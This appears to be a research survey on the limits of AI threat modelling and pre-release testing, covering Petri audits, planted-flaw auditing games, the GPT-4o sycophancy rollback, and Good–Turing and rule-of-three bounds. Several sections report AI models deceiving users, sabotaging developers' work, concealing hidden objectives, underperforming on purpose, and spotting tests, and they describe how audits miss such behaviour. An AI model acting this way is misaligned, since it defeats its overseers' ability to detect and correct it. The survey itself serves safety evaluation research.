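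Downer accepts that people may read the Aloha case differently, but says his argument doesn't depend on it. If even the best engineering knowledge can be wrong, some accidents must result from reasonable mistakes. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are, and Downer thinks many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational failures. He also expects companies to use the argument to escape blame. Aloha, for example, could have protested that nobody understood how the cracks would join up, although its own inspectors had missed detectable cracks.

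Testers can also identify a danger correctly but build their test on a mistaken belief about how much someone could get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of whether AI models could exploit a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on its first attempt and in all of them when it could try repeatedly.

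### The theories that scientists missed

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists, too, usually overlook some possible explanations. They often choose a theory by ruling out every other explanation they have thought of, which works only if the true explanation was among those they considered. An assessor who rules out every listed threat and then declares a model safe reasons in much the same way.

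*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main historical cases, which concern nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that a parent's features directly caused the child's, and didn't consider that the same inherited material might cause both. August Weismann didn't conceive of how every specialised cell could hold a full copy of the organism's hereditary information. Later biologists accepted both ideas, so able scientists had missed serious possibilities. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

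Some philosophers reply that a rival theory isn't worth worrying about until somebody can produce it. Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, says, "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". People who insist on a named threat argue similarly. Kyle Stanford agrees that a bare possibility isn't a good reason for doubt, so he relies on the historical record.

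Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford shows only what a few individuals missed. The scientific community found the missing ideas fairly quickly by historical standards, and it is now much larger. This is a good argument for involving more people in the search for threats. But biologists didn't take up Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance until 1900, 32 years after Darwin published his own theory of inheritance, and a wait that long wouldn't help a company that plans to release a model next month.

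Ruhmkorff's stronger objection is that Stanford chose a biased sample. Stanford studied theories that scientists later replaced with something new, so each case was bound to include an alternative they had missed. The sample can't show how often there is no alternative left to find. In Ruhmkorff's comparison, people may be bad at noticing tigers, but it doesn't follow that there is always a tiger. Similarly, the fact that AI developers keep adding threats to their lists shows that they overlook things, but not that any particular model poses a serious danger they have missed.

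Mizrahi argues that if unconceived theories are a reason to doubt science, then unconceived objections are a reason to doubt Stanford's view of science. That may be a problem for Stanford's view, but it gives a safety assessor no reason to think a model is safe. Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, more usefully asks what scientists have a duty to look for. An AI company can't be obliged to think of everything, but it could be obliged to search in the ways known to work and to follow up what it finds.

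Stanford's argument is also about whether theories are true, and engineers can often use a false one successfully. As Downer points out, Newton's mechanics would have served them as well as Einstein's until at least the middle of the twentieth century. An idea nobody has had matters to an assessor only if it would make some serious harm possible.

### When the model is more inventive than its assessors

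Metal fatigue doesn't depend on what inspectors expect, but a clever model can find routes to harm that its assessors never considered. Zvi objected to relying on a list of threats for this reason. Barnett and Thiergart think models may notice different things from people because they learn from different material. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that human experts would miss.

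Barnett and Thiergart conclude that this may make comprehensive threat modelling "extremely difficult". Shevlane and colleagues also called it difficult to anticipate every pathway to harm, while Carpenter and colleagues call it impossible, but their positions are closer than those words suggest. Shevlane and colleagues thought it impossible to anticipate fully how a model would interact with a complex environment after release, and Carpenter and colleagues would not have designed a procedure for imagining catastrophes if they thought doing so was useless.

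The disagreement matters most for what a developer can claim. If anticipating every threat is only difficult, a developer with enough staff might one day be able to call its list complete. If it is impossible, every developer would always have to argue that its omissions are small or that its safeguards would work despite them.

"Impossible" is ambiguous, though. It may mean that assessors can never be certain they have thought of everything, which is what the Lewis panel said about reactors and is true of almost any activity. It may also mean that people could never conceive of some routes, however long they tried, but there is less evidence for this stronger claim. Darwin would presumably have understood genes if somebody had explained them to him, and much of a model's advantage may come from considering more ideas in less time. That is still a large advantage if the assessors have only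 a few weeks.

Assessors can reduce this advantage by using AI models themselves, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest. This should help most with human misuse, because attackers and assessors can ask the same model for ideas. Assessors can also use versions of the model that most attackers can't get. Barnett and Thiergart think tests for misuse are reliable only if assessors are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They expect assessors to be better at this than amateurs, but perhaps not better than a state with large resources and its own experts. If somebody steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them, assessors lose most of their advantage.

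AI assistance is less useful when the model may be the adversary. If developers ask it how it might escape their control, it could leave out the method it intends to use. They could ask a weaker model they trust more, but then the assessor would again be less inventive than the model it assesses. Training doesn't solve this either. Developers can train a model to show an ability they know how to demonstrate, such as exploiting a familiar security flaw. But for a kind of attack nobody has discovered, as Barnett and Thiergart write, "We can't train on examples we don't have."

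Experts also have to judge the ideas an AI assistant produces. If it suggests 10,000 routes to disaster, most will be worthless, and the experts may reject a real one because it conflicts with what they know. Barnett and Thiergart worry that this will get harder if AI systems take over AI research, since people may no longer understand that research well enough to know which abilities to test.

A model's inventiveness has limits too. Nobody could have designed an atomic bomb in 1930 by reasoning alone, because physicists still had to discover the neutron and fission by experiment. If a weapon depends on an undiscovered fact, a model can't reliably design it until someone, or the model itself, runs the necessary experiments. Assessors therefore have good reason to examine which laboratories and instruments a model can use, even if they can't guess what it would discover with them.

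### From "unavoidable" to "unacceptable" or "tolerable"

Nearly everyone in this dispute could agree that any list of threats will always be incomplete. But no one can decide what to do from that alone, because it is equally true of ordinary settings such as a kitchen.

Improving an assessment is still worthwhile even if it can't be complete. Lewis and colleagues said that completeness was impossible, but still told the Commission to use the method more widely, and to do so faster. They thought it was particularly good for deciding where to direct research and inspections. They advised against using it to state absolute probabilities without enough data, and wanted analysts to admit the limits of their knowledge without feeling pressure to quantify what they couldn't. Their advice is rather different from asking AI developers to publish a guess for the risk they can't describe.

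Aviation also improved after the Aloha accident. The FAA required airlines to run corrosion control programmes, and it later required manufacturers to show by full-scale testing that widespread fatigue wouldn't occur within an aircraft's design life. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had never been another accident like Aloha's.

The gap may be small even if nobody can close it. In a later paper, Downer argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons specific to aviation. The 2010 paper suggests some of those reasons. Aircraft makers change their designs slowly, and for years they were reluctant to replace aluminium with newer composites because they would have lost the benefit of decades of knowledge about aluminium's behaviour. They have also learned from hundreds of fatal accidents.

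A critic who argues from an unavoidable gap that AI development should stop also needs premises about how much harm the missing threats could do and how likely they are. Collman and colleagues argue that even the worst bridge collapse can't kill a billion people, whereas nobody knows the upper limit for frontier AI. But they still need reasons to think the risk is high enough to justify stopping. Their expectation that superintelligence would end in disaster depends on a view of how such a system would behave. Someone who rejected that view could agree with them about every omission in the companies' lists and still want development to continue.

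Others treat the gap as a normal part of using any technology. Downer argues that refusing to fly until engineers have resolved every disagreement is "in essence, to say that we should never fly airplanes", and he calls occasional failure "a levy of modernity". But applying this view to frontier AI requires assuming that people could survive the failures and learn from them, and that the technology would change slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful.

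Even in aviation, investigators can't always learn from one accident in time to prevent the next. Aloha's pilots landed their aircraft, so investigators could examine it. When metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, in January 1954, the wreckage fell into the sea and investigators couldn't work out the cause. A second Comet crashed that April, before they understood the problem.

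According to Downer, epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems and tend to recur until somebody understands the cause. Both points should worry AI developers, because they replace their models often, and a flaw in one model may be present in every copy, just as a design flaw affects every aircraft of the same type.

Aviation became safer by learning from its crashes, and some AI failures can be handled the same way. If a model breaks into a website during a test, its developer can read the logs, fix the problem and tell other companies. It is harder to accept an unknown risk from a model that can do kinds of research no earlier model could. If that research could lead to irreversible harm, being able to learn from it afterward offers little reassurance.

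## Whether open-ended testing of a model finds dangers nobody named

If learning from a disaster afterwards isn't good enough, testers have to find the danger before release, even when nobody has told them what to look for. Experiments can partly answer whether open-ended testing can do this, and researchers have run several since 2025.

Testers who work without a list of dangers still need a way to choose what the model should do and a standard for deciding which results are worrying. If a tester spends an afternoon talking to a new model about whatever comes to mind, she chooses the topics by her own interests and judges the answers by her sense of how a helpful assistant behaves. She would notice if the model insulted her, but probably not if it was extraordinarily good at predicting how metals crack, because she wouldn't ask about that, and if she did, she couldn't tell a brilliant answer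 from a plausible one.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every developer do a more disciplined version of this, and the European Union's code of practice now calls for something similar. Under this proposal, a developer first works through published catalogues of risks, leaving one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer writes its threat models before training finishes. Once the model can be tested, staff and outsiders do open-ended red-teaming to find what the threat models missed. The testers need expertise, time and proper access, and the developer promises not to suppress what outsiders find. Any risk that looks severe goes through increasingly thorough reviews and eventually gets its own threat model.

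Campos and colleagues give a model that can read very long prompts as an example of a possible discovery. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only by using what it learned in training, and so removed the dangerous papers from the training data. A user could then paste those papers into the prompt, and the developer would have to redo its assessment. This is a new route to harm in a domain already on the list, so it is the mildest kind of unspecified threat. They ask for a systematic method of exploring the model but don't supply one. What the red team tries and what it finds worrying would depend mostly on who is on it.

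### Letting a model set the tasks

People can try only so many things in the weeks before a release, so researchers have begun to use AI models to explore. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which a "scientist" model tests a "subject" model. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks it has already set, proposes a new kind of task and writes code to score it. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one. Otherwise the subject attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness. The researchers tell the scientist to make its tasks new and interesting, but not which abilities to look for.

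With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, and human reviewers judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. In one surprising result, GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to change "dog" to "cat" when it also had to reverse and capitalise the words of a sentence.

The search was far from finished after 5,000 rounds, because about a fifth of the proposals were still new. When Lu and colleagues repeated it from different starting points, they got much the same collection of tasks. That makes the method reproducible, but it also suggests that a scientist model consistently favors certain kinds of task, so repeating the search won't reveal much about the kinds it tends not to generate. Switching to a different scientist model helped more. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, including some in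 odd areas such as quantum-inspired biology. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientist models, much as Potts and colleagues recommended several methods for the London clinic.

Some tasks have a single right answer that code can check, and GPT-4o judged the rest. Its job was to decide whether the subject had done the task, not to assess danger. Its verdicts mostly matched people's, with an F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines wrongful passes and missed passes, where 1 is perfect). It passed the subject slightly too often, and it agreed with people less often on the tasks they found very difficult. This weakness matters because a dangerous new ability would probably show up in very difficult tasks.

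One success that Lu and colleagues present as surprising shows how this can go wrong. The task was to identify a solid object from descriptions of its front, side and top. The object is seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid anyway. Current models would no doubt set better puzzles and mark them more carefully, but a judge with the same instructions would still give equally brilliant answers about a harmless crystal and a dangerous one the same mark.

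### What Petri looks for

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, explores how a model behaves. A person writes a short seed instruction that describes a situation, and an auditor model acts it out, playing the users and inventing the files and tools that the target model sees. A judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

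*Petri Bloom*, by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri, describes the tool as "bring your own scenarios", so people supply the situations, at least in outline. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says the writers of these scenarios, called seeds, draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They also include situations that may matter only for more capable models. The January 2026 version had 181 seeds. Two auditor models each acted out every seed, producing 362 conversations per target model, and three judges scored each conversation.

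The judges worked from a fixed list of traits, which included deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse, taking drastic action that nobody had requested, and remarking that the situation looked like a test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 scored unusually high for deceiving users. Newer models have since replaced all three. The scores helped Anthropic's researchers find the relevant conversations, and by reading them the researchers noticed that Grok 4 often did something nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned.

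Petri's scores are good for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the average depends on how many of the seeds invite misbehaviour. Anthropic calls such evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible details, which cut the rate at which Claude models recognised tests by a median of 47%. As a side effect, some of the temptations were so well hidden among everyday details that the models missed them.

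The result also depends on how well somebody has described the behaviour to the auditor. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, asked Petri's auditors to look for particular faults in coding models, including reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it rose to 6.1 when the researchers gave the auditor records of the target's work on a related benchmark. Giving auditors only the abstract of the paper behind the benchmark, with no records, reproduced most of the increase. In two pairings, giving auditors a real codebase for inspiration lowered the average, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

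The target models were the same throughout, so a low score may mean only that the auditor had a poor idea of what to try. This is good evidence for insisting on a named threat. If one paragraph about a known fault makes such a difference, an auditor with no description of the fault is at a serious disadvantage. But the abstract didn't help when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, so a name and a description aren't always enough.

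Slater and colleagues also had to replace their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused too often. In tests of whether models would follow harmful instructions, a safety filter blocked many of the requests to their GPT-5.6 auditor as possible cybersecurity risks. Such refusals and filters may hinder any outside group that uses AI models to explore another model for unfamiliar dangers.

### Hiding a flaw and asking others to find it

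Nobody can grade a search for unknown dangers directly, because nobody knows what it should have found. Researchers can instead plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 by training a model to exploit biases in a reward model, the separate system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model for other researchers to use, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

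Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams and one flaw are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Later experiments have used more models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested a lighter version of the company's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two they hadn't. Petri ran about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher who does this job for real releases then had two hours to classify the five models. The researcher got all five right, and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

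The automated part of the audit caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It nearly always scored individual conversations correctly, but the averages obscured the damning ones, and its overall summary left them out. The two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the averages even less useful. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. One of the most helpful scores was for bizarre behaviour, a category that doesn't name any danger. So a search can succeed with a very vague standard if somebody reads the strangest results instead of averaging them. But here the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

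Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the search harder. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain conversations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model for each of 13 sets of tools, including these:

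| What the investigator had | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus conversations already collected with Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model begin its reply with chosen words, on many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, on many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue plain text, on many prompts | 58.0% |

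Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the investigator found it in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

The investigator did worse with Petri's conversations than without them because it relied on them too much. When it had read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. In half of those runs it followed up Petri's suspicions, such as self-preservation, which were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. The default seeds that produced these conversations were mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage. An unrelated list of suspicions can therefore make a search narrower than no list at all. The conversations did help with some behaviours. For example, the investigator caught models that agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts with the conversations, compared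 with 17 without them.

Another failure is more worrying for anyone who hopes to find unnamed dangers. One model became wildly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the investigator mislabeled it as sycophancy, the well-known habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a follow-up from November 2026, has a much better success rate. Its method, which retrains a limited part of the model, worked on all seven AuditBench models in the experiment. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model. This is a sensible way to try out a new tool, but a real danger may appear far less often, and nobody would know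 which prompts trigger it.

Planted flaws are easier to find for other reasons too. The investigator knows there is something to find, whereas testers of a real model must decide when to stop looking. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that brief extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during normal training may be spread more widely. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when it was new, and a stronger one would presumably find more.

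The answer key limits what these experiments can show. Someone has to describe a flaw to plant it, so every planted flaw is one that a person has already thought of. The experiments measure how well an auditor finds a danger that the experimenters know about and the auditor hasn't been told about. An auditor who discovered a real and unfamiliar fault in one of these models would lose marks, because it wouldn't match the key. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since the ordinary model they started from had quirks of its own.

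### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company missed this flaw even though its own testers had partly noticed it.

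OpenAI's automated tests of the new model had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines discouraged sycophantic behaviour. The managers gave the favourable results more weight than the staff's vague unease and released the model.

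The case shows that people can react to a fault before they can name it. It doesn't show that testers can find a danger no one has conceived of, because sycophancy was already familiar and had just been left off the list of release tests. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and thinks this probably made the model too eager to please. The user trial was almost bound to miss the problem, because it asked users whether they liked the model, and a model that is too eager to please is likely to do well on that question.

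The testers had noticed something but lacked the authority to stop the release. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good. That seems right, though such a promise is hard to keep. One case can't show how reliable the impressions are, because experienced testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off when nothing is wrong with it. If OpenAI recorded these impressions and what happened after each release, it would learn how much weight to give them.

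### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The most consequential discovery from testing so far became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that helps keep the internet secure. Their researchers made these discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They reported the flaws to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

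Whether this was an unspecified threat depends on how finely one describes threats. Nobody had specified these weaknesses, since nobody knew about them. But OpenAI has listed cyberattacks as a danger since 2023, and both companies deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities. A clear warning also came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious attack on HAWK, a newly designed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. By then anyone could have specified the threat that a model would find a flaw in a widely used algorithm and somebody would use it to read or forge protected messages.

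Checking whether the existing tests and safeguards covered the threat is a practical way to settle the question. The tests did, since researchers used them to find the weaknesses. The safeguards evidently needed more work, because both companies are now strengthening them to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. So this was a new route to harm in a listed domain. It is impressive evidence that testing before a model's release can find a specific danger no one knew about, but the testers were searching a domain they had already chosen.

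Cryptography also suits this kind of search unusually well because testers have a definite target and can often check results easily. If a model produces an attack meant to recover a secret key, they can run it and see whether it works. Subtler results, such as a modest improvement on a known attack, take experts longer to check. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, cryptographers have always trusted a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so it was natural to let models try.

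The companies haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, there may not be many more within reach of today's models, by the same reasoning Potts and colleagues applied to the two workshops at the London clinic.

### Odd behaviour and hidden ability

Open-ended testing works better for behaviour than for ability because people already have a standard for behaviour. Anyone who has used an assistant knows roughly how it should act, so someone who reads enough conversations can notice sabotage or flattery without a list of problems to look for. People have no similar standard for ability. Skill at chemistry isn't odd in a model that people use for chemistry, and it is unlikely to show until somebody gives the model a chemistry problem.

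Barnett and Thiergart describe capability test results as lower bounds. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt or better tools. A model can also pick up missing knowledge from documents in its prompt, as in the example from Campos and colleagues. It may also hide an ability. In another experiment with planted flaws, which Sheshadri and colleagues mention briefly, studying the models' outputs wasn't enough to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

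Suppose a model could work out a new class of weapon from published research on materials. It might go through thousands of Petri conversations without doing anything strange, because none of them posed the problem. A scientist model of the kind Lu and colleagues use might happen to propose a relevant task, perhaps a question about how crystals store energy. The judge would then only mark the answer as a success or a failure, as instructed. To recognise the danger, the judge would have to see both that the physics was right and what somebody could do with it. The imaginary HAZOP team with its store of radium also asked the right question, but dismissed it because no known physics supplied an answer.

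Developers could improve on this fairly cheaply by having models attempt open problems in many sciences and asking specialists to review the unexpected successes for possible harm. This would work best in mathematics and software, where a computer can check many of the answers. Specialists might have to make an unfamiliar material or device to be sure that it worked, and they would have good reason not to make it if they suspected it was a weapon.

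## When data can bound a danger nobody has described

However carefully testers search a model, the developer has to ask how much they missed. Potts and colleagues could estimate this for the London clinic because two teams had made separate lists. Other methods can replace some of the guesswork about unlisted risk with data, using only one set of test results or a record of similar events outside the test.

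### Failures that turn up only once

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 test sessions with a coding agent and sorts the failures by type. Some types keep recurring, while 12 appear exactly once, each in a different session. The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next session will produce a type of failure nobody has seen:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ sessions = 12 ÷ 2,000 = 0.6%

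This works because the developer can set aside each session in turn and check whether its type of failure appears in the other 1,999. For 12 sessions, it doesn't. If the next session is like the rest, it has about a 12 in 2,000 chance of revealing a new type of failure, and the developer can estimate this without describing the missing types.

The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have missed in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program vast numbers of inputs to look for flaws. A fuzzer that has found no flaws still finds new paths through the program, and an undiscovered flaw should normally lie on a path it has not yet found. The chance of finding a new path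 is therefore an upper limit on the chance of finding a new flaw. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later showed that the usual estimators can badly understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts during testing. Many fuzzers increasingly focus on inputs like those that have just revealed something, so their chance of finding a particular flaw rises over time. An engineer who relied on the usual estimators might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer than planned to reach the intended level of safety. Red-teamers adapt in much the same way, dropping attacks that fail and refining those that nearly work, so a simple count from their results could also mislead a developer.

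The estimate can also be far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a fuzzer's hundredth run enters an unexplored part of a program and passes through about a thousand new pieces of code. Dividing the number of pieces seen only once by the number of runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. A long session with an AI agent could inflate the estimate in the same way if one mistake led to dozens of new failures.

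*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the decision to release an AI system. A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks.

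The method works like a gambler who repeatedly bets that the chance of a new type of failure is already below some level, such as 10%. Each session without a new type earns the gambler a little, and each new type costs much more. Once the gambler has multiplied the original stake by 20, the developer can stop, with at most a 5% chance of having stopped too soon.

They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the agents' failures into 538 types with the help of an AI judge. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that fewer than one session in ten would fail in a new way. Using a cheaper, less accurate labeller for most of the work cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

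The result depends on how finely the developer sorts failures. Deleting a customer's database and deleting a test database could count as one type or two. If every failure counts as unique, the chance of a new one never falls, however long the testing lasts. Li and colleagues suggest calling a failure new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the count to situations that a system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

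### Why the count misses catastrophes

The Good–Turing estimate does not depend on how severe the failures are. The developer would get 0.6% whether the 12 rare failures were all misformatted dates or one of them had shut down a hospital, and the types not yet seen could also be trivial or terrible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

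A judge also has to recognise a failure before counting it. If the judge marked the recipe for an unheard-of weapon as acceptable, the estimate wouldn't change. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that even thorough attackers can't find a harm the developers left out if they only work through a fixed set. Gaikwad found that prompts in languages other than English brought out harms in a current model that English benchmarks missed.

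The estimate also assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference, but only if the developer knows how much more common each task will be in real use than it was in testing, and nobody knows this about attackers. Suppose one prompt in ten billion would make a model do something disastrous. Ordinary users would hardly ever send it and testers would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could send it a thousand times in an afternoon. New abilities cause a similar problem, because people will give a stronger model tasks they never gave the old one.

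### What a clean record can show

A developer may have no failures of the relevant kind to count. Doctors face the same problem when a complication has never happened, and they use the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who report no complications, and say it applies when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is below about 3%.

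If the chance of disaster in each trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

The table applies the rule to an AI model that people will use for a billion sessions after release.

| Clean test sessions | Upper limit on the chance per session | Disasters this allows in a billion sessions |
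|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean sessions, the developer still can't exclude 300,000 disasters. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that. These limits are too low if the trials aren't independent. If a model would misbehave only when it had access to the company's servers, a million sessions without that access would reveal nothing about that danger.

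*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that clean test results are much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 or only one in 200. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold. For one in 1,000 versus one in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and for one in 100,000 versus one in 200,000, the odds hardly change.

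Kaur also shows that a skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. But the developer has to know those two percentages to calculate this. Researchers can estimate them for a planted flaw by giving the team models with and without it, but not for a danger nobody has described, because they have no examples of models that pose it.

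Testers can forecast even very rare behaviour if they can name what they fear. They estimate the small chance of a harmful answer to each of many requests, then use extreme-value statistics to predict the highest chance they would find in a larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses this approach to project how risks grow with the scale of deployment, in the hope that past requests will represent future ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests forecasts on 309 requests, each in 25 wordings, using 30% of them to predict the worst among the rest. Testers using either method must decide in advance which answers count as harmful.

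Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a program would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

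Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. If engineers combine several separately written programs, they can't just multiply the failure rates, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should have the same worry.

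AI developers can run many sessions at once, so they don't have to wait a million years. But they would still have to run and judge three billion representative sessions to reach the last row of the table, and repeat this for any model different enough that the old results no longer applied.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists who worried about particle colliders had a much longer record than any test could provide, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, the damage should be visible by now. This holds however the destruction would work, so physicists can use the record to limit the risk from dangers they haven't thought of. It is the best example of a measured limit on an unspecified threat.

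Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, applied it to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which was expected to produce about 200 billion collisions between gold nuclei over ten years. One fear was that empty space might be unstable, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a different state. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. But about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened near enough, and long enough ago, for the effects to have reached the Earth. Dividing the planned collisions by the natural ones gives the limit:

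(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

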